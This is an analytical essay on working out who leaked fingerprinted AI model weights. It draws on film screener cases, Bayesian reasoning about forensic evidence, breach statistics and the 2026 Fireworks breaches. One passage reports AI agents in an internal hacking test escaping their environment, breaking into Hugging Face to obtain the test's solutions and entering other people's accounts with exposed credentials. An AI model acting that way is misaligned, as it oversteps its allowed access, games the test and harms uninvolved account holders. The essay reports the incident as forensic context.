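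In 2017, an outside group called "thedarkoverlord" used a similar opening to obtain ten unseen episodes of the Netflix series *Orange Is the New Black*, which it then released. Netflix stated that a production vendor used by several major television studios "had its security compromised". *Held Hostage* (McClellan and McClellan, 2018) uses the case to explain that hackers attack suppliers because a studio may spend heavily on security while the small company that edits its sound does not. If Netflix had marked the vendor's copy, the match would have led to the vendor, the company the hackers had broken into.

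Luckily for this vendor, the hackers boasted and taunted other networks on Twitter, so nobody had to wonder whether the vendor had published the episodes itself. If a thief posted a model anonymously, Birch could not point to a similar boast.

In a 2011 investigation, the FBI had an internet address as well as a watermark. The Screen Actors Guild, a union whose members vote on film awards, had mailed each member a code for watching screeners through iTunes, and the films carried unique watermarks. A monitoring company watched an account on the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay and captured the internet address from which it was uploading one of the films. Investigators subpoenaed the internet provider to learn whose connection it was, then obtained a warrant to search the home. iClarified's *iTunes Screeners Have Traceable Watermarks, FBI Raids Uploader's Apartment* (2011) summarises a Wired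 report on the investigation.

The watermark showed whose viewing code had produced the file, the internet address showed where someone was uploading it, and both led to the same man. Together they are much stronger evidence than either alone, because a stranger who had stolen the code would probably have uploaded the film from somewhere else. They are not conclusive, since a flatmate could have used both the code and the connection. The report described only a suspicion, although its headline called the man the uploader.

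A man charged in 2005 with uploading *Finding Neverland* also seems not to have been the person who was sent the film. The copy had gone to someone who received screeners from the Producers Guild of America, another awards body, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the charge, *Corona, California Man Faces Federal Criminal Charges for Uploading 'Finding Neverland'* (2005). The announcement named the accused man but referred to the recipient only by role. The people who handled the other cases could also have left the recipients unnamed.

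### Being named in public

Newspapers named Caridi before investigators had arrested anyone. Bruce Davis of the Academy declined to say which member he was investigating, but someone familiar with the inquiry gave the name to the Los Angeles Times. After Sprague's arrest, the FBI named Caridi in its announcements and said in one that it had not charged him with any crime. Caridi's lawyer said Caridi was embarrassed to learn that his name was associated with the film. By then Caridi had admitted sending the tapes, so the published story was at least about something he had done.

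Kosove's name came out just as quickly, again through unnamed sources, but with no comparable evidence behind it. TheWrap's headline, *FBI Traces Pirated 'Hateful Eight' Screener to Alcon Executive*, was accurate, and the article included his denial. Business Insider reported that there was no evidence against him, but repeated his name. This reporting was not careless. The investigators had found only one name, that of the person the studio had intended the disc for, so anyone writing about the leak had to write about him.

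A denial like Kosove's is also hard to confirm. He couldn't prove that he had never held the disc. Only finding out who took it would have cleared him completely, and that depended on the FBI. News of the trace spread in two days, but if the FBI ever found out whether his denial was true, that finding got far less attention.

Fuller and Mazurov illustrate the same weakness with someone who secretly takes a document from another person's briefcase. A trace would lead to the briefcase's owner. They also point to the technique's name, "traitor tracing", which dates from 1994 and implies that the recipient is guilty, much as "leaker" does in the papers on model fingerprints. A 1983 classification had only distributors, users and opponents, which allowed for an opponent who steals from a user.

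Some studios print the recipient's name visibly across the picture, so everyone who downloads a leaked copy can read it. Fuller and Mazurov mention several celebrities whose names became public this way. TorrentFreak's article about Kosove also links two famous broadcasters to earlier leaks but doesn't explain how either copy got out. A fingerprint in model weights is more private, since only someone with the developer's secret queries and register can connect the file to a licensee. But the marks in Caridi's tapes and Kosove's disc were also hidden, and both men's names soon became public because people who knew about the investigations talked.

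It is hard to judge how much harm the publicity did. Caridi said in 2017 that losing his Academy membership hadn't affected his career or social life very much, though he was 70 when the Academy expelled him and had never been a star. The coverage doesn't show how the publicity affected Kosove. A company that depends on its suppliers' trust could plausibly lose more than either man. Other developers might refuse to give Birch their weights after reading that a leak had been "traced to Birch", and they probably wouldn't follow the investigation to its end. Mistral protected its early-access customer from this by not naming it.

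### How far the comparison carries

Leaked model weights are harder to investigate than a leaked screener. A screener disc is a single object, so agents at Alcon could in principle list and question everyone who had held it between the assistant's signature and the upload. Birch's copy of the weights might be on several servers, in backups, and on a machine where an engineer was testing it. A thief could copy it from any of these without removing a file.

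The contrast is only partial, because a film recipient could also still have the original while strangers were downloading copies. Morarity left with only a drive, and Sprague sent at least one of the original tapes back to Caridi after copying it, according to Warner's complaint. A well-run server, however, can record who opened a file and how much data left the building, and there is no such record for a disc on a desk. The 2011 case, in which investigators had an individual viewing code and an internet address as well as a mark, is probably the best guide to investigating leaked weights well.

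The motives may also differ. Caridi seems to have lent his tapes out of generosity, and anyone with a television could enjoy them. Fewer people have a use for a large model, and fewer still have the hardware to run it. Casual lending is therefore probably rarer among licensees, although the Mistral leak suggests that it still happens. Valuable weights might also attract well-funded thieves who wouldn't bother to steal a film that will be in cinemas within a week.

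These cases also can't be used to estimate how often the recipient is to blame. Most became public because prosecutors charged someone or because the recipient was well known. TorrentFreak wrote in 2015 that more than a dozen screeners leaked every year, and most of those leaks have no public account of whose copy it was. Fuller and Mazurov found no visible case of anyone being caught over the screener leaks that followed *The Hateful Eight*. They conclude that such traces are either uncommon or stay private. If studios usually settle the matter with a phone call to the recipient, the private cases could include many more people like Caridi, or many more whose discs somebody else took.

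## How likely is it that the named licensee leaked the copy on purpose?

The film cases can't show how often the recipient is to blame, but we can calculate how much a match should change someone's opinion, whatever they believed before. In the example below, which uses invented figures, the match raises the chance from 0.25% to 5% that Birch's managers decided to leak the weights. Raising it further would take other evidence. An engineer might also post the file on purpose, against the company's wishes, but the example counts that separately because the company didn't choose it.

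### Source, activity and offence

Forensic scientists had the same difficulty when DNA tests became sensitive enough to work on tiny samples. According to *Interpreting small quantities of DNA* (2002), the emphasis was shifting from "whose DNA is this?" to "how did this DNA get here?" *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions* gives the example of a knife from a stabbing with someone's DNA on the handle. One side says this person stabbed the victim, and the other says the person had only shaken hands with the attacker. A better DNA test wouldn't settle the argument, because both sides agree whose DNA it is.

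Forensic scientists keep such questions apart by sorting claims into levels, called the hierarchy of propositions, which Cook and colleagues set out in 1998. The criminal examples in the table are from the University of Dundee's *Hierarchy of propositions*.

| Level | Criminal example | Example for Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The glass on the defendant's clothing came from the smashed window | The leaked file derives from Birch's copy |
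| Activity | The defendant fired the gun | Birch's managers had the file posted online |
| Offence | The defendant committed murder | Birch deliberately broke its contract |

A match is evidence about where the leaked copy came from. Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* that inferring what someone did requires more knowledge of the circumstances. Laboratory evidence can't answer some questions at all. For example, DNA gives no information about intent or consent, and neither does a fingerprint in model weights.

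### What the match does to the odds

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a belief given new evidence. It is simplest when written in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19.

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Birch's fingerprint is the same whoever took the copy, so the match is equally probable whether Birch's managers leaked the weights or an intruder stole them. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the match doesn't change the odds between those two explanations. The ratio is very large for a theft from Birch compared with a theft from Alder, because a file stolen from Alder would almost never carry Birch's fingerprint.

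Suppose a developer has 20 licensees, and the leak is equally likely to have come from any of them. When a licensee's copy leaks, suppose there is a 5% chance that the company decided to leak it, a 25% chance that an employee acted alone, a 30% chance that a contractor or host was responsible, and a 40% chance that an outsider broke in. (Accidents count under whoever made the mistake.) Now suppose the leaked copy matches the one licensed to Birch, one of the 20.

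| Explanation | Before the match | After the match |
|---|---|---|
| Birch's managers decided to leak it | 0.25% | 5% |
| A Birch employee acted alone | 1.25% | 25% |
| Birch's contractor or host was responsible | 1.5% | 30% |
| An outsider stole it from Birch | 2% | 40% |
| The leak came from another licensee's copy | 95% | 0% |

The first figure is one twentieth of 5%. The match rules out the other 19 licensees but doesn't change how likely the four explanations involving Birch are relative to each other. Their probabilities added up to 5% before the match and must now add up to 100%, so each becomes 20 times as large.

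The number of licensees does not affect the result. With 1,000 of them, the chance that Birch's managers were behind the leak would be 0.005% before the match and still 5% after it. A developer with that many customers could truthfully say that the match had made a deliberate leak by Birch a thousand times more likely, but that increase alone would not show whether Birch did it.

A likelihood ratio of exactly 1 is a slight simplification. Managers planning a leak would know that the developer had registered the copy to them, so they might try to damage the fingerprint first. A thief who didn't care whether Birch was blamed might not bother. If such efforts halved the chance of a readable match after a deliberate leak, finding one would be weak evidence in Birch's favour and would lower the probability of a deliberate leak by its managers from 5% to about 2.6%.

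A murder case in England shows what can go wrong when a jury hears evidence of this kind without its likelihood ratio. In 2001 a jury convicted Barry George of killing the television presenter Jill Dando. The evidence included a single particle of firearms residue that investigators had found in his coat pocket almost a year after the shooting. A prosecution expert later estimated that the chance of finding such a particle was 1 in 100 whether or not George was the killer. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in *George v R* (2007) because this evidence had misled the jury, and a second jury acquitted him.

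*When ‘neutral’ evidence still has probative value* uses the George case to warn against dismissing evidence because its likelihood ratio is 1 for one pair of claims, since the ratio may be different for another pair. A match's ratio also depends on which claims are compared. The match is 21 times more probable if Birch's managers leaked the weights than if they didn't, because the second possibility includes leaks from the other 19 licensees. The match therefore supports the claim that Birch leaked on purpose, but that claim is still 95% likely to be false.

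The prosecutor's fallacy is confusing the probability of the evidence if a claim is true with the probability of the claim given the evidence. Hicks and colleagues describe a doping case in which a scientist reported a 99.9999999% probability that a urine sample came from the athlete's sister. The athlete had a half-sister but no full sister. People can make the same error with the very small false-alarm rates of model fingerprints. If an unrelated model has a chance of less than one in 10²⁴ of passing the test, it doesn't follow that the chance that Birch is innocent is equally small.

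### Traces of a break-in

Evidence that would differ depending on who took the copy would be more useful. Hicks and colleagues give the example of two men who admit being in a stolen car when it crashed, but each say the other was driving. Finding both men's DNA somewhere in the car would not help the court decide who drove, whereas DNA on the driver's airbag might. At Birch, the equivalent of the airbag DNA would be traces of an intrusion on the servers that held the weights.

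Suppose a search would find such traces 50% of the time if an outsider had broken in, and 2% of the time under each of the other explanations, perhaps because of an unrelated attack. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.02, or 25. Finding the traces would therefore raise the odds of the intruder explanation from 40:60 to 1,000:60, a probability of about 94%.

| Explanation | After the match | If the search finds traces | If it finds none |
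|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' decision | 5% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Lone employee | 25% | 2.4% | 31.1% |
| Contractor or host | 30% | 2.8% | 37.3% |
| Outside intruder | 40% | 94.3% | 25.4% |

Finding traces of an intruder nearly settles the matter, but finding none only lowers the probability that an intruder leaked the copy from 40% to about 25%, because the search would miss half of all intrusions. Most of that difference goes to employees, contractors and hosts, and the probability that the managers leaked it rises by little more than one percentage point.

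Hicks and colleagues point out that absence of evidence is sometimes evidence of absence, and that one has to work out when. Here it depends on how likely the search was to detect an intrusion. If Birch had kept so few logs that a search would detect only one intrusion in ten, finding nothing would leave the probability of an intruder at 38%. If the search would detect 95% of intrusions, finding nothing would cut that probability to about 3%. Even then, the probability that the managers leaked the copy would rise only to 8%, since a lone employee and a contractor or host would still be much more likely. A developer's announcement that there is "no sign of a hack" is therefore very weak evidence that Birch leaked the copy on purpose.

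Signs of an intrusion can also be weaker evidence than they seem, because many companies have had some kind of intrusion. If one in five companies would show similar traces without any theft of weights, finding them would raise the probability that an intruder stole the weights to only about 63%. Traces that connect the intruder to the weight file itself are much better evidence than malware on an office laptop.

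Faked traces are a worse problem. Suppose that managers who leaked the weights had a 50% chance of leaving convincing fake traces of a break-in. Finding traces would then raise the probability of a deliberate leak from 5% to about 11%, because the traces would make the employee and the host less likely sources. An intruder would still be by far the most likely explanation, at 85%. So it matters whether Birch could have altered the records that the investigators rely on.

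### How much depends on the starting figures

The 5% for a managers' decision is invented, and someone who distrusts Birch might choose a higher figure. The next table shows how changing that figure affects the probability that Birch's managers decided to leak the weights. The other three explanations share the remainder in the same proportions as before.

| Starting figure, unchanged by the match | If the search finds traces | If it finds none |
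|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 24% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 56% |

A search that finds nothing changes people's estimates only slightly. Someone who then thinks Birch probably leaked the copy on purpose either started out thinking that half of all leaks are company decisions or has other evidence. If the search finds traces that Birch couldn't have faked, even that person should lower their estimate to about 8%.

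Forensic scientists disagree about who should supply the numbers. Hicks and colleagues say the judge or jury should set the starting odds and the expert should provide the likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that Bayesian decision theory applies to a person's own decisions and doesn't justify giving one person's ratio to another. They want experts to show how much the ratio changes under different reasonable assumptions. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) reports that Lund and Iyer have since argued that experts should help lay people form their own ratios.

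This dispute hardly matters for the match, since any reasonable assumptions give a huge ratio between licensees and a ratio near 1 within one licensee. It matters more for a search, where figures such as 0.5 and 0.02 depend on somebody's judgement of Birch's logs, so Lund and Iyer seem right to demand a range there. The engineers who read the fingerprint may know nothing about those logs, and they have no special knowledge of how often companies leak on purpose.

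### What real figures exist

No statistics exist for leaks of model weights, but there are some for data breaches in general. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in data from October 2024 to November 2025. Outsiders were behind 88% of them, and insiders were involved in 12%. Business partners rarely carried out a breach themselves.

Errors account for most of the 12%. They caused nearly 9% of breaches, while deliberate misuse of access caused just under 4%. Even the misuse was often fairly innocent, since the motive was convenience in 60% of those cases, as when an employee emails company data to a personal account to work at home. Another 33% involved money.

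Verizon also found that 48% of breaches involved a third party, up from 30% a year earlier. The 48% includes attacks through a flaw in a supplier's software, break-ins at a company that stores the victim's data, and intruders who use a supplier's connection to reach the victim. In most such cases the culprit is presumably still an outsider, and Verizon counts a partner as the culprit only if the partner initiated the incident. The figure is therefore poor support for accusing the host, or for the 30% that the example gives to contractors and hosts, but it is a good reason to search the host's systems as well as Birch's.

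Verizon's split makes an intruder considerably more likely than the example did. If the managers' probability stays at 5% and the other 95% is divided between outsiders and insiders in a ratio of 88 to 12, the intruder's probability starts at about 84%. After a search that finds nothing, it would still be 72%, and the managers' would be about 8%, so an outside theft would remain the best explanation.

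There are several reasons not to rely on this result. The breaches involve all kinds of data, and 48% of them involved ransomware, whose users want payment from the victim and have little use for a 100-gigabyte model. The internal share also varies by industry, from 5% in manufacturing to 22% in education. Verizon warns that its figures for misuse depend partly on how well its contributors can detect malicious insiders. Most importantly, the report contains no figure for managers who decide to publish another company's property. A company whose managers had done this would either keep quiet or report a theft, and the reported theft might be counted in the 88%.

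An older study of films seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process*, Byers, Cranor and colleagues (2003) concluded that industry insiders had leaked 77% of the copies they examined. They started with 312 films that had been in the American box office top 50 between January 2002 and June 2003, and found copies of 183 on file-sharing networks. They downloaded an average of about 5% of each copy and had people check the picture, sound and any markings in the resulting 285 samples.

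A sample counted as an insider leak if it met any one of five conditions:

- It appeared before the film reached cinemas.
- It was visibly unfinished, for example with a microphone in shot.
- It carried industry text or a visible watermark.
- Someone had filmed it well from a cinema screen but apparently taken the sound directly from the projector, and it appeared before the home release.
- It came from a DVD or videotape and appeared before the official release of that format.

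Byers and colleagues attributed 220 of their 285 samples to insiders, but they defined an insider as anyone in production or distribution other than the final consumer. That includes projectionists, DVD factory workers and shop assistants as well as award voters. Only 35 of the 285 samples had a watermark or text marker, although the researchers suspected that leakers had removed the text from many others. They also acknowledged that some of the DVD copies may have come from ordinary customers of shops that sold discs early.

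The study is also about source rather than activity. Its conditions show at what stage someone copied the film, but not who copied it. If a burglar had taken a marked screener from a voter's home and put it online, the study would have counted that as an insider leak. The 77% therefore can't be used as the probability that a named recipient is guilty. An equivalent figure for model weights would mean that most leaked copies came from somewhere in the chain of developers, licensees and hosts, which a match already shows for the copy in question.

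### What would justify more suspicion

Strong evidence against Birch can outweigh a low starting probability. A starting probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so the evidence would need a combined likelihood ratio of 19 to make a deliberate leak as likely as not, and 361 to make it 95% likely. The ratios below are also illustrative.

Birch might have had a motive. Perhaps the developer was about to end its licence, or Birch sold a service that would benefit if everyone could run the model for free. Suppose that half of companies that leak on purpose have a visible motive of this sort, compared with a tenth of those whose copies leak in other ways. The motive is then five times as common among deliberate leakers, which raises the probability of a deliberate leak from 5% to about 21%. Only an unusual motive would raise it this much. A wish to save money is weak evidence because nearly every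 licensee has it. A bitter dispute with the developer may also have angered Birch's engineers, which would make a leak by a lone employee more likely too.

If a second marked copy from Birch leaks, it becomes more likely that someone inside the company leaked the first, although a company that changed nothing after one theft might simply suffer another. Suppose the chance of a second leak is 50% if the managers were responsible for the first, 40% if a lone employee was, 20% if a contractor or host was, and 10% if an intruder was. A second leak would then raise the probability that the managers were responsible from 5% to 11%, and the probability that a lone employee was from 25% to 44%. Verizon's contributors have found that a small group of people often commits many of an organisation's policy violations, which makes one careless or dishonest employee a natural suspect. The leak of seven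 films marked to Carmine Caridi likewise pointed to someone with regular access to his tapes.

A false account from Birch could count for more. Suppose Birch says a thief took the weights in March, but the leaked file contains changes that its engineers made in May. If a company that leaked on purpose had a 60% chance of giving an account that the evidence contradicts, and any other company had a 10% chance, the ratio would be 6. This would raise the probability of a deliberate leak from 5% to 24%. But a confused company can get its dates wrong, and an employee who leaked the weights may be misleading the managers. Having no account is much weaker evidence, because in most kinds of leak nobody in charge at Birch would know what had happened.

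Together, the motive and the false account would have a ratio of 30 and bring the probability of a deliberate leak to about 61%. A search that found no traces would raise it to about 67%. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, whichever explanation is true. A company in a dispute with the developer may let lawyers write its statements, and those could be evasive or wrong even if the company is innocent. Multiplying the ratios for the motive and the false account would then partly count the same evidence twice, and the true figure would be lower than 61%.

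## What evidence can show that the copy was stolen?

A search of Birch's systems rarely settles whether the copy was stolen, because it turns up many small pieces of evidence and most of them fit more than one explanation. If someone read the weight file with an engineer's password, for example, the engineer may be dishonest, or a thief may have had the password.

### Where the copies were and who could read them

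The investigator first needs a list of every place where Birch's marked copy existed before the leak. There might be copies in the host's storage, on the servers that ran the model, in a nightly backup and on a machine where an engineer was testing changes. The developer may also have a duplicate on the server from which Birch downloaded its copy. A thief could have taken the file from any of these places, so the list needs to be complete. If Birch forgets the test machine, the investigator can search all the others thoroughly, find nothing and wrongly conclude that nobody broke in.

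Companies tend to record planned copies, but an engineer who puts the file on a spare server may not tell anyone. Investigators can check Birch's list of copies by searching for files of the right size, but only on machines that still exist.

They also need to know who could read the file in each place on the day of the theft. Permissions change, and a list printed after the leak would leave out an engineer who resigned in the spring. The list should also include accounts that programs use and any access keys that Birch gave its suppliers, because anyone who has a key can use it. People who aren't on the list are less likely suspects, but being on it proves very little, because if one of 30 people with access took the file, the list also includes 29 who didn't.

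### Storage and network logs

A storage log can record which account opened the weight file, when, and from which internet address. This is some of the best evidence available because it concerns the file itself. But cloud services often log reads of individual files only if the customer has turned this on, and many companies delete old logs to save money. If Birch keeps logs for 90 days and learns of the leak six months after the theft, the logs from the day of the theft will be gone. Someone summarising the investigation in a hurry might still report "no sign of unauthorised access", but a missing log is not evidence for or against a theft.

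Network logs record how much data left a machine and where it went. Suppose Birch's model has 70 billion weights, about the size of the leaked Mistral model. At 16 bits per weight, the file is 140 gigabytes, and copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take just under 19 minutes at best. At 4 bits per weight, the file is 35 gigabytes, and copying it could take less than five minutes.

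These figures show that an intruder who was connected for only ten minutes could have taken the 4-bit file over that link, but not the 16-bit one. An investigator who looks only for a transfer of 140 gigabytes would therefore miss the theft of a smaller version that Birch had made for cheaper hardware. An alert may not prevent a theft this fast, because the copy would probably be gone by the time someone at the host had read it.

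A transfer of the right size doesn't prove theft either, because network logs usually record a transfer's size and destination but not its contents. A 140-gigabyte transfer from Birch's servers at three in the morning might have been a backup. Birch's servers may also load the whole file from storage each time they restart, which would fill the storage log with complete reads unrelated to any theft.

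A cloud bill can also record the theft, but the charge may be too small to notice. If a cloud company charges ten cents a gigabyte for outgoing data, stealing a 140-gigabyte model adds $14 to the bill. The victim is more likely to notice charges from stolen access to a model. Greig reports that Google's security researchers have been investigating criminals who take over companies' access to AI models and resell it, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day.

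### Whose account it was

Login records contain the time of each login and often the device and location. They identify the account, which someone other than its owner may have been using. If someone logged in from a country where Birch has no staff and opened the weight file minutes later, that is good evidence of an intruder, although an engineer on holiday could leave the same records.

An incident in July 2026 shows that an investigator who treats the account holder as the culprit could be badly wrong. During an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. OpenAI (2026) at first described only the route into Hugging Face. A week later it added that the agents had also found publicly exposed credentials (passwords or access keys) and used them to enter four accounts on four other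 services. They relayed traffic and prepared parts of the attack through one account, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two.

The logs of those services would presumably list all this activity under the account holders' names. Someone who traced the attack back from Hugging Face might have reached the owner of the relay account, whose only mistake was leaving a password where others could find it.

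A customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, was in a similar position. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, this customer had put a service online that let anyone run code without logging in, and an agent used it during the same intrusion. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) that Modal's own platform was not compromised. If both accounts are correct, Modal would have records of an attack that ran under an uninvolved customer's name.

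These account holders were lucky that the company whose agents had used their accounts investigated and published its findings. A thief who reached Birch's weights through someone else's account would be unlikely to do the same, and an impatient investigator might look no further than the account holder named in the log.

### The leaked file and its first appearance

The file can help date the theft. If it contains changes that Birch's engineers made on May 10, nobody took it before then. But a file without those changes could still have been stolen later, because old versions survive in backups, and a thief who broke in during August could have taken one from April.

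The file's format may also help show where it was taken from. If only one of Birch's servers held a 4-bit version and the leaked file is identical to it, the thief probably took it from that server or its backup. A file that is only similar is much weaker evidence, because quantising tools are public and a thief could have taken the 16-bit file and quantised it with the same tool Birch used.

The date the file first appeared online sets the other limit, since whoever posted it must have had it by then. If Birch's May 10 version appeared on July 2, the investigator has 53 days of logs to search. The whole period matters, because the thief may have waited before posting the file, or sold it privately to someone who posted it much later. Greig describes a similar division of labour among criminals who resell access to AI models, in which some groups only break in and then hand over to others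 who make the money. The file may also have been posted before anyone noticed it.

The poster may also give a false account of how they got the file. In June 2026 someone offered to sell what they said was a large set of data from Notion, a workplace software company. According to *Security update (July ‘26)* (Pyykonen, 2026), Notion investigated with an outside partner and concluded that the seller had made the whole thing up. Notion had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the outside partner's involvement makes it easier to believe. If a stranger claimed to have hacked Birch, the investigator would need to check the claim against the logs, particularly because a dishonest employee could have written it.

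### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks was breached twice in October 2026, the second time through its cloud provider. The breaches are a good test of how much anyone can know in the first weeks after a theft, because Fireworks, which has more than 10,000 customers, is the kind of company that might hold a licensee's weights.

On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. The intruder had reached passwords and keys that some customers had stored with the company for evaluation jobs. Fireworks published its first bulletin on October 9 (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). In it, the company said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the requests customers send to models and the replies) (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*).

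A month later, on November 9, Fireworks published a longer account. By then it had hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The inquiry into the first breach had found that, for a limited set of accounts, the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The revision concerned the same breach as the first bulletin.

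It isn't clear whether "incomplete models" were models still in training or partial copies of finished ones. The difference would matter to a developer with a leaked file, because a thief can't run a model from half its weights. No report connects the breach with a public leak of a model.

The second breach began on October 23 at an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day the attackers used that breach to reach the machines and run a job. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report Claims Journal reprinted, that tens of thousands of files were involved, some containing customer data. Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day, 杨 reports, and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since October 25. It linked the first breach to a known criminal group but didn't say who was behind the second,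 and it hasn't explained how the first intruders got its credentials.

Three other companies, Uber, Cursor and Notion, have reported connected breaches. All four had to add to or correct what they first knew.

| Company | First finding | Later finding | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | October 9: no evidence of access to customers' models | November 9: the intruders had reached incomplete models | 31 |
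| Uber | October 9: someone had used a provider's credentials to enter its account | October 13: the data they reached included personal information | 4 |
| Cursor | October 29: its marketplace was distributing malicious files | November 13: the attack began with a key that Fireworks held | 15 |
| Notion | November 2: the intruders had reached only artificial test data | November 8: they had also reached customers' chats with its AI | 6 |

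Uber's data breach shows that a theft can occur without triggering a security alert. In its notice to regulators Uber didn't name the provider involved, but TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers’ License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). The intruders took names, addresses and driver's licence details from a cloud storage account that Uber had created for the provider's work. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) reports that Uber's security systems raised no alert because the intruders logged in with the provider's valid credentials. The theft therefore looked like ordinary access by the provider, even though Uber's own cloud security team managed the storage, according to Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks*.

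David's timeline, which draws on Uber's notice, puts the access to Uber's data on October 7, the day after Fireworks had found the misuse and begun to contain it. If the provider was Fireworks, at least one stolen credential still worked after the discovery. An investigator looking for a theft of weights should therefore also check for activity after the day somebody noticed the intruder.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a read-only key to some shared storage. According to Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026), the storage held records of coding sessions, mainly from 2025, and some of the records still contained credentials. The attacker used these credentials to enter several of Cursor's internal services and found another credential there. They used that one to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code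 extension in Cursor's marketplace, where up to 5,000 people may have downloaded them over about 11 hours.

Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, notes that the malicious copies carried Anthropic's genuine identifier, although nobody had broken into Anthropic. Anyone who looked only at the identifier would have started with the wrong company. Cursor took two weeks to trace the attack through its own systems to the stolen Fireworks key, and by then Fireworks had had a second breach.

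Notion's notice, *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), describes how the company learned of its breach in stages. On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had reached a small set of data, and Notion found only artificial test data in it. On November 6, Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and two days later it confirmed the final dataset. Notion found its customers' chats only when it examined that dataset.

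The same would probably happen with stolen weights. The cloud company may know how the intruder got in, but not what was in the files. The host may know whose files they were, and only the customer may be able to recognise the contents. An investigator needs answers from all three, and each may wait for another. Similar delays have occurred outside the Fireworks case. Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, became aware on November 9, 2025, that an attacker had broken in, and shared the affected dataset with OpenAI 16 days later.

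David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the Uber, Cursor and Notion breaches. Different criminals may have used different stolen credentials. If a model leaked from one of these companies, its developer couldn't assume that the attacker who took the driver's licences had also taken the weights.

Fireworks' first bulletin may have been honest, since three days is not long to search for evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its first notice about the July intrusion, was more careful, saying that the company was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data. If Birch had stored its weights with Fireworks and the file had appeared online in mid-October, Birch would have pointed to the October 6 breach. The developer might have accused Birch of inventing an excuse. It could have replied, accurately at the time,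 that Fireworks had found no access to customers' models, but by November 9 that would no longer have been true.

### Why an employee is harder to detect

An intruder has to get into Birch's systems, find the weight file and obtain permission to read it. Each step can leave a trace, such as a login from an unfamiliar address or a search through folders that the account's owner never opens. An engineer who works on the model already has access, knows where the file is and opens it as part of the job, so the log entry for a theft may be identical to one for routine work.

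Suppose ten of Birch's engineers each load the full file once a week. The storage log then contains about 520 complete reads a year. Even if one of them was the theft, an alert for every complete read would produce about 519 false alarms, and the staff would soon ignore it. An alert only for complete reads by people outside the team would be far more useful against an intruder, but it would never catch a team member.

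A dishonest engineer's actions after reading the weights could still expose them. Sending 140 gigabytes to a private storage account is unusual, and so is connecting a large portable drive to a server. But if Birch lets engineers keep the model on their own work machines, the engineer may make the last copy somewhere that Birch doesn't log. An admission may then be the only good evidence, as with William Morarity's portable drive.

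Stolen credentials can make a theft look like routine work, as happened with the provider's login at Uber. An employee who took Birch's weights could therefore blame a stolen password, and that defence wouldn't be absurd. An investigator would have to look for details that a distant thief could not easily have matched, such as whether the login came from the employee's usual laptop while the employee was in the building. Even such a match wouldn't be conclusive, because an intruder could have taken control of the laptop.

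### Who controls the evidence

Birch and its host hold nearly all of these records, and Birch gains if the investigation finds an intruder. Birch could skew the findings without forging anything, by searching hard for a break-in, stopping when it found some malware, and never asking what its managers were doing.

The developer, by contrast, has an interest in Birch being found at fault, because it may then be able to claim damages and fewer people will ask whether the copy came from its own servers. It also has records that Birch can't see, such as the logs of the server that delivered the copy and the list of its own staff who could read the copy. An inquiry that examined only Birch's systems would leave out the developer's, which are also a possible source of the leak.

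Suppliers also have reputations to protect. Notion wrote that the Fireworks incident "was not a breach of our systems", and OpenAI wrote almost the same thing about the break-in at Mixpanel. Modal said its platform was not compromised, and Cursor said the same about its production systems. These statements may all be accurate, and they help customers judge their own risk. But after a leak of weights, every company in the chain might send the developer a similar letter saying the theft happened somewhere else.

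Companies usually hire outsiders to help investigate. Fireworks hired Unit 42, and Cursor brought in external experts. OpenAI has worked with the security company CrowdStrike and, on a separate assessment of its models' behaviour, with two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. An outside firm has its own reputation at stake and may look where the company would rather it didn't. The findings Fireworks published after hiring Unit 42 were worse for the company than its first bulletin, although it might have reached them alone. But the company under investigation normally chooses the investigators, pays them and decides which systems they see. OpenAI said METR and Redwood would publish the terms of their engagement and the scope of their work along with their findings, which would at least let readers see what the two had not examined.

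The steps that stop an intruder can also destroy evidence that outsiders would need to study. Notion deleted all its data at Fireworks on November 4, two days before it learned that customer data might be involved. This was a sensible way to protect customers, and Fireworks could still supply the affected dataset afterwards. Cursor rebuilt its marketplace and redeployed its production systems, which is also good practice. But if a company rebuilds a server without first copying its disk, it may erase the only traces of how the intruder got in.

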